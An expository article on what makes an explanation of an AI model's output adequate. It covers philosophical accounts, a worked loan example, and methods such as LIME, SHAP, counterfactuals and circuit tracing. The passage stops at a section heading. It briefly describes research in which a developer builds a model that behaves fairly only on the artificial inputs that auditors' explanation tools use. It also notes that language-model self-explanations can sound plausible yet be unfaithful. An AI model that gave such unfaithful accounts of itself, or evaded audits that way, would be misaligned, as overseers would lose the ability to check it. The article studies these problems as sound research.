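# What counts as an adequate explanation of an AI model's output, and who decides

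## What an explanation of a model's output explains

An explanation of an AI model's output answers the question of why the model gave that output. Lenders, employers and parole boards act on such outputs, and the people affected often want an explanation, as do the engineers who repair the systems and the officials who check them. There is no agreed standard for when an explanation is good enough. Mittelstadt reports in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* that the field lacks broadly agreed definitions even of "explanation" and "interpretability". This is partly because people use "why" to ask several different questions.

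### Models, weights and outputs

In AI, a model is a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to data. During training, a procedure adjusts the function's internal numbers, called weights or parameters, until the function's results match many examples well enough. The output is the result, such as a probability or a category, that the trained function returns for a given input. A neural network is a model made of many layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up, and passes on a transformed result.

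A language model is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of a text, and it writes whole answers by repeating that prediction. Many language models first write out steps towards the answer, which researchers call the chain of thought. A language model can also write an explanation of its own output, called a self-explanation. Both are also outputs with their own causes, so neither is guaranteed to describe what produced the answer.

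Someone with a copy of a network can read every weight and repeat every calculation, but this doesn't explain why the network produced a particular output. One obstacle is size. Buijsman (2023) writes in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* that models can have up to a trillion parameters, and that their individual calculations have no easily understandable meaning, so even their designers find them hard to interpret.

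A printout of every multiplication in a network would not show which ones are relevant to the output, however patiently someone read it. In *Explanation*, Woodward illustrates the problem with an example from the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock. A chalked cue strikes the cue ball, which strikes the eight ball, and both momentum and a smudge of blue chalk are passed along. A complete record of these contacts would include both, but nothing in it would show that the momentum affects where the eight ball goes and the chalk does not. The network's weights are still useful, since anyone who has them can run the model again on altered inputs and see what changes. But the explanation then comes from comparing the runs, and a person has to choose which alterations to try.

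### A refused loan

A hypothetical lender uses a model to estimate the risk that an applicant will default, and refuses anyone whose estimated risk is above 30%. The model uses two inputs.

| Income | Credit history | Estimated risk | Lender's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Long | 10% | Approve |
| Low | Long | 20% | Approve |
| Good | Short | 25% | Approve |
| Low | Short | 40% | Refuse |

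The applicant has a low income and a short credit history, and the lender refuses her. She would have got the loan if she'd had only one of these shortcomings. The two also interact. Low income alone adds 10 percentage points to the best case of 10%, and short history alone adds 15. Adding both effects would give 35%, but the model gives 40%.

The model's output is the 40%. The refusal comes from the lender's rule, and with a limit of 45% the same output would have led to a loan.

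Real credit models use many more inputs. This one fits in a table, so nothing about it is hidden or too complicated to follow, but people can still misunderstand each other when they discuss why it gave its output.

### Four questions about one output

The applicant's "why?" could be any of these:

- What did the system compute? It read a low income and a short history, returned 40%, and compared that with 30%.
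- Why this output rather than another? With a good income the estimate would have been 25%, and with a long history 20%.
- Was the output right? That depends on how many applicants like her default, and on whether 30% is a defensible place to draw the line.
- Why did people build the system to give it? The developer chose income and credit history as signs of ability to repay, and the lender chose how much risk to accept.

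A true answer to one of these questions can be useless for another. The record of what the system computed for this applicant covers only the bottom row of the table. It is accurate and complete for her case, but she couldn't learn from it whether a longer credit history alone would have changed the result.

Suppose the lender tells her that it would have. That is true of the model even if the model is badly wrong about the world. If only 15 in 100 applicants with a low income and a short history default, the estimate is wrong, but the lender has still explained it correctly. If 40 in 100 default, the estimate is sound, but that does not show how the model arrived at it, because a different model that used postcodes might also return 40% for her. An accurate estimate also would not show that the refusal was justified, because the lender might have no good case for a limit of 30%.

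Knowing a system's purpose doesn't explain a particular output either. The developer may have meant the model to track ability to repay, but a typing error in the income field may have produced this 40%, and a statement of the model's purpose wouldn't reveal that error. Studying the model, however closely, also wouldn't reveal why the lender chose 30% as its limit, because the limit isn't in the model.

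Mittelstadt similarly puts questions about how a model functions and how it produced a specific output under interpretability, and questions about how people designed, tested and governed the system under transparency. In his example, a person given a high score by a criminal risk system could ask why she got that score, and also how and on what data the developers trained the model, and whether its use is morally or legally justified. Yao (2021) goes further in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, arguing that different types of explanation need different criteria of success. Yao distinguishes explanations that expose a model's inner mechanisms from those that make an output understandable, those that support stable generalisations about the model's behaviour, and those that justify its use in a social setting. Yao holds that one type may depend on another, but none can replace the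 others.

### Three accounts of explanation

In the mid-twentieth century, the leading view among philosophers of science, due above all to Carl Hempel, was that explaining an event means deducing it from laws of nature and the circumstances. Woodward reviews the examples that damaged this view. One can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, the angle of the sun and the laws of optics, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. Men who regularly take birth control pills never get pregnant, but the pills aren't the reason. Causation seems to be missing from both examples.

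Lewis argued in *Causal Explanation* that "to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history." Causal histories are enormous. A car crash's history includes the icy road, the bald tyre, the drunk driver, the blind corner, the oncoming car, and the causes of each of these. People who name different items as "the cause" may agree about what happened but differ over which part of the history matters for their inquiry. The causes of the loan refusal likewise include the applicant's income, her credit history, the lender's limit and the past loans in the training data.

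If any true piece of causal history explains a little, the standard of adequacy has to come from somewhere else, and Lewis lists the ways in which an act of explaining can fall short:

- The information may be false.
- It may be true but thin.
- The explainer may have had no good reason to believe it, and be right by luck.
- The recipient may know it already.
- It may concern a part of the history that the recipient didn't ask about.
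- It may come in a jumble, in too great a quantity, or too unconvincingly for the recipient to believe.
- It may leave an earlier mistake of the recipient's standing.

A language model's explanation can be right by luck. The model could write "the credit history was too short" because refusal letters usually contain such phrases, and the sentence could happen to be true. Lewis also denies that an explanation has any merit for telling people what they hope to hear, even a small merit to weigh against its being false.

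David Lewis has a test for questions of the form "why this rather than that?". The answer must give a cause of this that would not equally have been a cause of that. He visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, because Monash University invited him. His liking for good philosophy and plenty of trains was also a cause of the visit, but it doesn't answer the question because it would equally have been a cause of a visit to any of the other places. The same test applies when a lender refuses an applicant because she has a low income and a short credit history. If she asks why the lender refused her and approved her brother, who has a low income and a long history, the right answer is her short history. Her low income is also a cause of the refusal, but her brother has a low income too. If she compares herself with an approved colleague who has a good income and a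 short history, the right answer is her low income.

Woodward (2000) holds that an explanation must describe a relationship that someone could in principle use to control the outcome, and that shows how the outcome would change if other things changed. In the full definition, which Buijsman quotes from Woodward's later work, an explanation of why a variable Y has the value y states a generalisation about how Y changes with another variable X, along with the actual value of X. Both must be at least approximately true. The generalisation must give y for the actual value of X, and correctly give a different result for at least one other value that an intervention could give to X. An intervention is, roughly, a change to X that affects Y only through X.

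In the loan case, Y is the estimated risk and X could be credit history. At a low income, the estimate is 40% with a short history and 20% with a long one. This generalisation, together with the fact that the applicant's history is short, meets the minimum for an explanation. The whole table is a better explanation because we can use it to answer more questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

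When X is an input to a model, intervening on the model is different from changing X in the world. Editing one field on a form leaves the others as they were, but an applicant who spends three years building up a credit history may find that her income has changed too. Cause and effect can also be reversed between the model and the world. A flagpole's height determines the length of its shadow, but a program that estimates the height from the shadow returns its answer because of the shadow. Similarly, a short credit history can explain the 40% without causing anyone to default.

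Another account starts from the questioner. Van Fraassen (1980) argues in *Pragmatics of Explanation* that to explain something is to answer a question beginning with "why", and he therefore builds his account on an analysis of what these questions ask. The same words can express different questions, depending on which alternatives the questioner has in mind. *Explanation's Many Contrasts* summarises van Fraassen's idea roughly as the view that to explain a fact is to show what picked it out from a set of possibilities that did not come true. Buijsman borrows an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton, who asked his three-year-old son why he had thrown his food on the floor. The boy said he was full. That may explain why he threw the food rather than eating it, but Lipton wanted to know why he threw it rather than leaving it on his plate.

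Context plays a larger role in van Fraassen's account than in Lewis's. In *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology*, a chapter of his book *The Scientific Image*, van Fraassen calls the term "explains" radically context-dependent, and counts the speaker, the audience and the circumstances among the basic factors in any use of language. On his account, the questioner's interests help determine what sort of information is relevant at all. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that the account has no adequate way to restrict what may count as relevant, and so would admit some very strange explanations. Van Fraassen does, however, require an explanation to come from an acceptable theory, so pleasing the audience is not enough. He also denies that a theory's ability to answer the questions people care about is a reason to think it true.

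The accounts differ on whether the audience is part of what defines an explanation or matters only for how to give one. Mittelstadt thinks we can judge explanations of AI systems without settling this dispute. We can ask whether an explanation is true and complete about causes, and separately whether it conveys something relevant to its recipient. A full account of a model's workings could help an engineer find a fault but be useless to a loan applicant who wants to know which parts of her financial history counted most. Yao also treats truth and understanding as separate criteria, noting that physics teachers begin with Newtonian mechanics, which is only approximately true, because students understand it more easily.

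### Who asks, and what would satisfy them

Any such system involves four roles. The developer builds and trains the model. The deployer, here the lender, uses it in its own service or decisions. An overseer, such as a regulator or an auditor, checks how the deployer uses it. The decision subject, here the applicant, is the person the deployer makes a decision about. One organisation can fill two roles, as when a bank trains its own model. Yao, drawing on a review by Langer and colleagues, reports that developers want explanations for verification and better performance, deployers for acceptance and legal compliance, regulators for accountability, and affected people for fairness.

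The deployer usually chooses which explanation the decision subject gets. Our lender can truthfully tell the applicant that her credit history is too short and leave out her income and the 30% limit. Mittelstadt warns about this kind of selection. An explanation of a law school's admissions model could cite ethnicity, entrance exam results or several years of grades, and whoever controls the system can pick the factor that raises the fewest questions.

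Four standards are candidates for judging what the applicant receives.

- The explanation is faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the output. Faithfulness differs from plausibility, which is how far an explanation convinces a reader, whether or not it is faithful.
- The recipient understands it, and can use it to work out, for instance, what the model would return for a different applicant.
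- It gives reasons of the kind people give for their own acts, whether these are the considerations that moved the agent (motivating reasons) or those that count in favour of the act (normative reasons).
- It permits challenge, so that the decision subject can find an error or dispute a rule, which some laws also require.

An explanation can meet some standards of adequacy and fail another. Suppose the lender refused the applicant partly because it had wrongly recorded her income as low. A letter citing only her short credit history would give a real cause of the refusal, in words she understands, and she would recognise it as a reason. But the letter would omit the income entry she needed to contest.

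## Faithfulness and the explanations built from a model's inputs

The letter about the applicant's short credit history is convincing, but she can't tell from that whether it describes what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against confusing faithfulness with plausibility. In their example of plausibility without faithfulness, a developer trains a second model on explanations that people have written and uses it to write a similar text for each output of the first model. The texts will sound right because they resemble what people write, but nothing ties them to what the first model computed.

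When a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, Jacovi and Goldberg think the worst explanation may be one that is plausible but unfaithful. The judge would mistake it for the model's actual reasoning and give it legal weight.

People can't judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because they would already have to understand the model to tell whether the explanation matched it. Explanations that help users make better decisions aren't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the outputs with sensible-looking highlights and so make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

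According to Jacovi and Goldberg, researchers who do test faithfulness rely on one or more of these assumptions:

- Two models give the same outputs only if they reason in the same way.
- A model gives similar outputs for similar inputs only if it reasons about them similarly.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

The loan model violates the last assumption because its two inputs interact. The assumptions also make it much easier to prove a method unfaithful, which takes only one counterexample, than to prove it faithful. Any explanation simpler than the model loses some information, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail a strict test in some cases. They call for a graded standard, under which an explanation could be faithful enough for a particular model, task or kind of input.

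### Deleting the inputs that an explanation names

One way to get a graded score is to delete the words an explanation marks as important and run the model again. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets, defines two such scores. Let m(x) be the probability the model gives its chosen answer for the text x, and let r be the words the explanation marks as important.

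comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

If a model is 90% confident that a film review is positive, and its confidence falls to 30% when the words chosen by the explanation are removed, comprehensiveness is the drop of 0.60. Sufficiency is the drop when the model sees only those words, which is 0.05 if its confidence is then 85%. A faithful explanation should score high on comprehensiveness and low on sufficiency.

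DeYoung and colleagues compared several ways of ranking the words in film reviews, including attention weights, gradients and LIME. Attention weights are numbers inside the network that set how strongly it draws on each word. Gradients measure how the output responds to tiny changes in each word's numerical form. The next part of this section describes LIME. Each score below is an average over deletions of between 1% and 50% of the words. Agreement with people measures how well a ranking matches the words human annotators marked.

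| Ranking | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention weights agreed best with people, but LIME did best on both deletion scores, so the more plausible ranking was less faithful. But on long medical articles, where the model itself performed badly, LIME scored lower than gradients on comprehensiveness (0.006 against 0.046).

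When words are deleted from a text, a model's confidence may drop because those words mattered or because its training data included no texts with such gaps. The same problem arises with a loan form, because there is no natural way to delete someone's income, and entering zero describes a different and very unusual applicant.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues measured how much accuracy a network can lose because altered images look unfamiliar in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Their original network correctly classified 76.68% of the test photographs in ImageNet, a large image collection. Its accuracy fell to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a uniform value, but new networks trained on such images reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore still held most of the useful information, and the original network failed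 mainly because the images looked unfamiliar.

Their remedy, called ROAR (remove and retrain), deletes a method's highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains new networks on the altered images, and measures how far accuracy falls. Three widely used methods (gradient heatmaps, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop) did no better than a random choice of pixels. Two methods that combine many noisy estimates, VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, did much better. These results count against the basic methods, but only indirectly, because the retrained networks are not the network that the rankings were meant to explain. If two groups of pixels carry the same information, a new network can use one group when the other is missing, even if the original network relied entirely on the missing group.

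In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue instead that when replacing part of an input lowers a particular trained model's confidence, the replacement is undoubtedly the cause. They worry that the training data never taught the model how to treat such altered inputs. Its response then depends partly on the designer's settings and the network's random initial weights, and people don't expect an explanation to report those.

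In one example, a network learns to classify single words as positive or negative. Deleting the word leaves only a blank marker that the network never saw in training, so every importance score depends on the network's arbitrary output for that marker.

Hase and colleagues added copies of the training texts with most of the words removed, so that the model would learn to handle gaps. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. They then compared LIME and other explanation methods with a random search given the same amount of computation. Only their own search method consistently beat the random search. The training remedy suits models that are still to be built. A lender with a model already in use would have to retrain it, and the explanations would describe the new model rather than the one used to refuse the applicant.

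### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME as a way to explain any classifier faithfully. The name stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME is a post hoc method, and whoever uses it only has to be able to run the model, without seeing its weights. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, describes roughly these steps:

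1. Take the input to be explained, such as the applicant's form.
2. Make many altered copies, for example by changing the salary or the total debt.
3. Run the original model on each copy.
4. Fit a simple linear model to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original.
5. Report how much each feature counts in the linear model.

The loan model has only four possible inputs. If all four get equal weight, the best linear fit starts at 8.75% and adds 12.5 points for a low income and 17.5 for a short history. The fit gives our applicant 38.75% instead of the model's 40%, and it is also wrong by 1.25 points for each of the other three inputs.

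If almost all the weight goes to her own row and the two rows that differ from it in one respect, the best fit starts at 5% and adds 15 points for low income and 20 for short history. This fit matches the model on those three rows but is 5 points too low for the applicant with a good income and a long history. The model hasn't changed, but the points added for low income have risen from 12.5 to 15 because the fit now covers a smaller neighbourhood.

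Real models have too many possible inputs for LIME to try them all, so it relies on a sample. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as a source of uncertainty in LIME's explanations. A lender that ran LIME twice on the same application could get two different explanations.

LIME has still exposed real faults. Fleisher recounts a case from Ribeiro and colleagues in which a classifier distinguished wolves from huskies in photographs. LIME showed that the classifier was relying on snow in the background, which happened to appear in the training pictures of wolves. A developer who learns this knows the classifier will fail on other pictures, even if LIME's weights are only approximately right.

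### Shapley values and the reference applicant

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) used them to build SHAP, a method that gives each feature a share of a single output. They proved that only one method in a certain class of additive attributions has a set of desirable properties.

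The calculation starts from a reference applicant. It swaps in the real applicant's features one at a time, records how much each swap changes the estimate, and averages the results over every possible order of swapping. Let v(S) be the estimate when the features in the set S come from the real applicant and the others from the reference. With d features in total, the share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

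where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Two features can change in only two orders. The reference is the applicant with a good income and a long history, whose estimate is 10%. If income changes first, the estimate rises to 20%, then to 40% when history changes. If history changes first, the estimate rises to 25%, then to 40% when income changes. Averaging the two orders gives low income (10 + 15)/2 = 12.5 points and short history (15 + 20)/2 = 17.5 points, which add up to the full difference of 30 points. SHAP divides the 5 points that come from the interaction equally between the two features.

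A different reference gives a different explanation.

| Reference | Its estimate | Share of low income | Share of short history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good income, long history | 10% | 12.5 | 17.5 |
| Good income, short history | 25% | 15 | 0 |
| Low income, long history | 20% | 0 | 20 |
| All four kinds of applicant in equal numbers | 23.75% | 6.875 | 9.375 |

The reference plays the same role as the contrast in Lewis's account of explanation. If the lender compares the applicant with her colleague, who has a good income and a short history, her own history explains nothing, because his is short too. Each row is correct, but it would mislead her if she didn't know which comparison the lender had made.

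*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists commonly used references, including an input of all zeros, the population average, and samples from the training data. SHAP's users also have to decide what it means for a feature to be absent. They can replace the absent features with values from the reference, as in the table, or use the expected estimate given only the features that are present.

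These two approaches agree only when the features are independent of each other. Suppose half the lender's applicants have a good income and a long history, and the other half have a low income and a short history. The average estimate is 25%, which leaves 15 points to divide between this applicant's low income and short history. Filling the gaps from the reference population assigns 6.25 points to low income and 8.75 to short history. Using the expected estimate assigns 7.5 points to each, because the two features always occur together among these applicants, so learning either one raises the expected estimate to 40%.

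When SHAP fills in missing features without regard to the known ones, it creates combinations that don't exist among the applicants, such as a low income with a long history. Filling them in with estimates based on the known features avoids this, but it can credit a feature the model ignores because that feature tends to accompany one the model uses. Someone checking whether a model relies on postcodes would therefore need to know which version of SHAP the lender ran.

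### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed using such statements to explain automated decisions. The formal version used in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) looks among the inputs that would get a different decision for one as close as possible to the real input. Someone first chooses how to measure closeness. A program then searches for such an input and reports how it differs from the original. Most programs find a close input but don't guarantee that it is the closest.

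Our applicant has two short counterfactuals, because either a good income or a long history would on its own have reversed the refusal. Which is closer depends on whether moving from a low to a good income counts as a smaller change than moving from a short to a long history, and the model provides no way to compare the two.

All of these statements about her are true together:

- Compared with the best applicant, short history accounts for more of the difference than low income.
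- Compared with her colleague, short history accounts for none of it.
- A long history alone would have halved her estimate and got her the loan.

They answer different questions. A lender that wants to avoid discussing credit histories can choose the colleague as the reference, and every number in the explanation will still be true.

Counterfactuals are easier to understand than a list of shares, but people tend to read too much into them. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and an account balance of $4,000. The bank refuses her a loan and suggests raising the balance to $14,000. She plans to earn more, save for two years and apply again. Her plan assumes that a higher income won't hurt, that a balance above $14,000 is at least as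 good as $14,000, and that being 34 makes no difference.

The counterfactual guarantees none of this. It correctly gives the model's decision for one other set of answers on the form, but a complicated model may refuse someone whose answers go slightly past those or differ in some other way. The applicant cannot tell whether her bank uses such a model.

### When methods miss the model or disagree

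Some explanations look reasonable but hardly depend on the model. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues designed tests for this problem in saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image a network supposedly relied on. According to *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), they randomised either the network's parameters or its training labels, then measured how much the maps changed.

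Replacing a trained network's weights with random ones erases everything it learned. If an attribution map stays the same afterward, it can't be showing what the network learned, even if it accurately outlines a dog in a photograph. A program that only traces edges would outline the dog too, without using the network. Sarpong and Commey list failures of such tests among the common problems of attribution methods. A map that does change may still be unfaithful, since it could depend on the weights and mark the wrong pixels.

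Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a dishonest developer can also fool LIME and SHAP. Both methods run the model on artificial inputs, many of which look unlike any real application. A lender could build a model that discriminates against real applicants but treats artificial-looking inputs fairly. The explanation would then mostly describe the fair behaviour, leaving an auditor who receives only the lender's explanations with little protection against this deception.

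Attribution methods can contradict each other even when everyone uses them honestly. Sarpong and Commey report that Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same output was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order of importance and 0 means no relation. Someone who used two of these methods could easily reach different conclusions about which feature mattered most.

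Sarpong and Commey think it is usually a mistake to ask which of the two methods is correct. Each depends on choices about the reference, the meaning of an absent feature or the size of the neighbourhood, and different choices produce different numbers. They want researchers to report these choices along with the result, and they supply a ten-item checklist. Reporting the choices would settle many disagreements like those in the loan table, where the numbers differ because the comparisons differ. It wouldn't settle all of them, because a method can also estimate its intended quantity poorly, as LIME does when its sample is too small.

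They also cite a theorem by Blair Bilodeau and colleagues, which in their summary proves that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once. How much this matters depends on which requirements one needs. A loan applicant would probably want a feature's share to show how her estimate would change if she changed that feature. SHAP doesn't guarantee this, even in a model with four rows. Compared with the best applicant, her income has a share of 12.5 points, but a good income would lower her estimate by 15. Compared with her colleague, her history has a share of 0, but changing it would lower her estimate by 20.

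Günther and colleagues point to a similar limit for complicated models. An attribution gives little reliable information about such a model unless the explanation stays roughly the same throughout some region around the input. SHAP's output doesn't show whether such a region exists.

### Whether the decision was wrong

An applicant refused a loan may care more about whether the model got her case wrong than about how it works. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that she can't learn this from the popular explanation methods. They say a refusal can be wrong by the lender's own standards either because she would in fact have repaid, or because her features didn't justify it, as when only 15% of people like her default and the lender accepts a risk of up to 30%.

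Explanations seem to help because people compare them with common sense. An applicant might learn from LIME that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances, and reasonably conclude that something is amiss. Freiesleben and colleagues prove what follows from such conflicts, granting that the common-sense rule is correct:

- A counterfactual may show that a very similar applicant would get the loan. If similar people should get the same decision, one of the two decisions is wrong, but the wrong one may be the other applicant's approval.
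- LIME may show a feature pushing in the wrong direction. If LIME's fit is close enough, some estimate nearby is inaccurate, though perhaps not by enough to change any decision.
- Anchors, a method that finds conditions under which the decision nearly always stays the same nearby, may conflict with a rule about what is sufficient for a loan. If the two conditions overlap enough, some decision nearby is wrong.

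None of these shows that the applicant's own refusal was wrong. Most models make errors on some inputs, so the lender could admit the error and stand by its decision. Freiesleben and colleagues discuss SHAP only in a footnote, where they reject a variant of it because the variant relies heavily on outputs for people very unlike the applicant.

They name three kinds of evidence that could justify a reversal. The simplest is a wrong entry on the form, with proof that the correct one would have led to approval. Another is relevant information that the model didn't use, such as drafts and handwritten notes from a student accused of cheating.

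The remaining kind is disagreement among equally good models. Developers make many arbitrary choices in training, and different choices can produce models that perform equally well overall but disagree about individuals. If 7 in 10 such models refuse the applicant and 3 in 10 approve her, then at least 3 in 10 are wrong about her, whichever answer is right. Freiesleben and colleagues treat that 30% as a lower bound on the chance that a model picked at random from the group is wrong about her. The bound assumes that her data are correct. It also assumes that the lender has no good reason to prefer the model it used, which the lender might well dispute.

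Their argument refutes the claim that an explanation alone can overturn a decision, but an explanation can still help someone who already has other evidence. If our applicant knows that the lender has wrongly recorded her income as low, she can use the statement that a good income would have got her the loan to challenge the refusal.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) also finds that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to detect errors in data or computation, and suggests letting people test a limited number of their own. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend this too, and recommend that lenders tell people what information about them the decision used. Both measures together would let the applicant find the wrong income and see what difference it made, whichever explanation the lender preferred.

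### Rudin's objection and Fleisher's reply

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that people should stop using post hoc explanations of opaque models for high-stakes decisions. An explanation that matched the original model completely would equal that model, making the original unnecessary. Any other explanation is wrong for some inputs, and the person who receives it can't tell whether her own input is one of them. Rudin prefers models that people can read directly, such as short decision trees. Fleisher reports Rudin's view that these are often about as accurate as opaque ones, but adds that many developers see a real loss of accuracy in tasks such as image recognition and translation.

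Rudin's argument is strong against methods like LIME, which replace the original model with a second one. It is much weaker against explanations that report a single fact. "With a long history, the model would have returned 20%" is completely accurate, even though it leaves a lot out and is nowhere near equal to the model.

The argument also depends on what the explanation is supposed to match. LIME's first fit to the loan table gets every estimate wrong by 1.25 points, but it puts all four kinds of applicant on the correct side of the 30% limit. Someone could therefore use it to predict the lender's decisions, but it would mislead anyone studying how income and history combine, because it includes no interaction between them.

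Rudin's practical advice holds despite these objections. If a readable model predicts as well as an opaque one, using it removes the risk that the explanation doesn't match how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg caution that a model's readability must itself be verified. Researchers had treated attention weights as a built-in explanation, and later work cast doubt on whether they were faithful. Even a truly readable model leaves open which explanation to give. The loan table is as readable as a model can be, and it still supports all the different explanations above.

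Fleisher defends post hoc methods by comparing them with scientific models. Critics say these methods offer only "ersatz understanding". As Fleisher states their argument, the explanation model computes something different from the original model and matches it imperfectly, so it probably doesn't give a significant degree of understanding. He accepts both premises but denies that the conclusion follows.

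The ideal gas law assumes that molecules don't attract one another and take up almost no space. These assumptions are false, but the law helps students understand something real about pressure and volume. Biologists use a model with an infinite, asexually reproducing population to explain why vampire bats share food.

Fleisher calls such deliberate falsehoods idealisations and says they have three benefits. They make a model simple enough to grasp, they mark what makes no important difference, and they set aside some real causes so others stand out. He argues that LIME does all three. It replaces a huge calculation with a short sum, greys out the parts of an image that hardly matter, and ignores large changes to the input so people can see the effect of small ones. On his account, people understand an output if they accept an explanation of it and can use the causal information it contains.

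This is a good answer to the claim that an imperfect match rules out understanding. Post hoc explanations are also easier to test than explanations of how bats evolved, which nobody can rerun. Anyone with access to a model can run it again and count how often the explanation predicts its outputs correctly.

The comparison with the gas law fits less well for the person who receives the explanation. Physicists know when the gas law fails, and they know it leaves out the attraction between molecules deliberately. A loan applicant has no such background. If she reads that her credit history had a share of 0, she will probably conclude, wrongly, that a longer history wouldn't have helped. She usually can't rerun the model to check.

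How much inaccuracy is acceptable also depends on the purpose. LIME's rough approximation was good enough to reveal that the classifier relied on snow. But Fleisher himself holds that telling an applicant her income was too low respects her right to an explanation only if income drove the decision. So an explanation for her may leave out minor causes but may not name the wrong one. He also concedes that methods disagree, that people can manipulate some of them, and that successful uses may be rare at present. On his view, lenders therefore still have to show that a particular explanation is good enough for the person who gets it.

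Günther and colleagues propose explanation cards, which state the conditions under which an explanation holds, much as a physics textbook does for the gas law. They wrote one for a decision tree trained on German credit data. It advises a refused applicant to save 100 Deutschmarks, and states that any larger sum will also work as long as she doesn't open a checking account. It also states that a new job or more dependants could change the result. The provider has to work out these guarantees before giving the explanation, so that the applicant doesn't have to guess.

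Such limits are fairly easy to read off a small decision tree and much harder to establish for a large neural network. A card also covers only how the output changes with the input. Two networks could use quite different internal calculations and still return the same estimate for every possible applicant, and running them on new applications would never reveal the difference.

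## Explanations from a model's internal mechanisms

To tell two such networks apart, someone has to look inside them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability do this and try to explain an output by the internal steps that led to it. They usually describe these steps as a circuit, a set of connected parts of the network that together produce a behaviour.

Explanations from a model's internal mechanisms are based on activations, the numbers that a network's units pass on for a particular input. One unit often responds to many unrelated things, so researchers look instead for features, which are patterns of activation that people can match to something they recognise, such as Texas or a number ending in 6.

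A feature can be active without affecting the output, just as a chalk mark on a billiard ball travels with the ball without affecting its path. To test whether a feature affects the output, researchers suppress it or replace it with another, then run the rest of the network. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this at Anthropic with the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin".

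A model that names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas could have memorised the answer, or it could have first worked out that Dallas is in Texas. Researchers suppressed the model's features for Texas and activated those for California, which they had found by replacing Dallas with Oakland in the same sentence. The answer changed to "Sacramento", so the model uses an intermediate step for the state. They also found direct connections from Dallas to Austin, which suggests that the model uses a shortcut alongside the two steps.

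### Building an attribution graph

The team found these features with an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps from a prompt to the next word. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Train a second network to reproduce the results of the model's layers of neurons from a large stock of features, with few active at once. For Claude 3.5 Haiku the stock held 30 million, and about 235 were active at each word or piece of a word.
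2. Put these features in place of the neurons. The result is a replacement model, which is easier to read than the original.
3. For the prompt under study, add a correction wherever the replacement's numbers differ from the original's. Copy the original's attention weights and hold them fixed.
4. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later feature and to the output.
5. Remove the parts with little influence. This typically cuts the number of items in the graph to a tenth and the behaviour explained by 20%.
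6. Name the remaining features, mainly by reading texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand.
7. Suppress or exchange these groups in the original model, and compare the results with what the graph predicts.

The calculation in step 4 is simple. If feature s has activation a(s), and w(s,t) is the weight of its connection to a later feature t, then s contributes

A(s,t) = a(s) × w(s,t)

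and the total input to t is the sum of these contributions. The contributions add up so neatly only because step 3 holds the attention weights, and some scaling factors, fixed.

The corrections make the replacement's output match the original's exactly for that prompt, so the match is no evidence that the two work in the same way. Without corrections, the best replacement for a smaller 18-layer model chose the same next word as the original in only about half of the test cases. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features left a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

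The graph shows each correction as an "error node", which affects later steps but has no explanation of its own. In one test, a user asked in scrambled spelling for malicious software, and the model refused. Almost everything in the graph for the scrambled words was error, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

Holding attention fixed also hides some steps. Given three options for the year the Second World War ended, the model correctly chose B, 1945. The graph traced this answer to a feature active on option B, but did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct.

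### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

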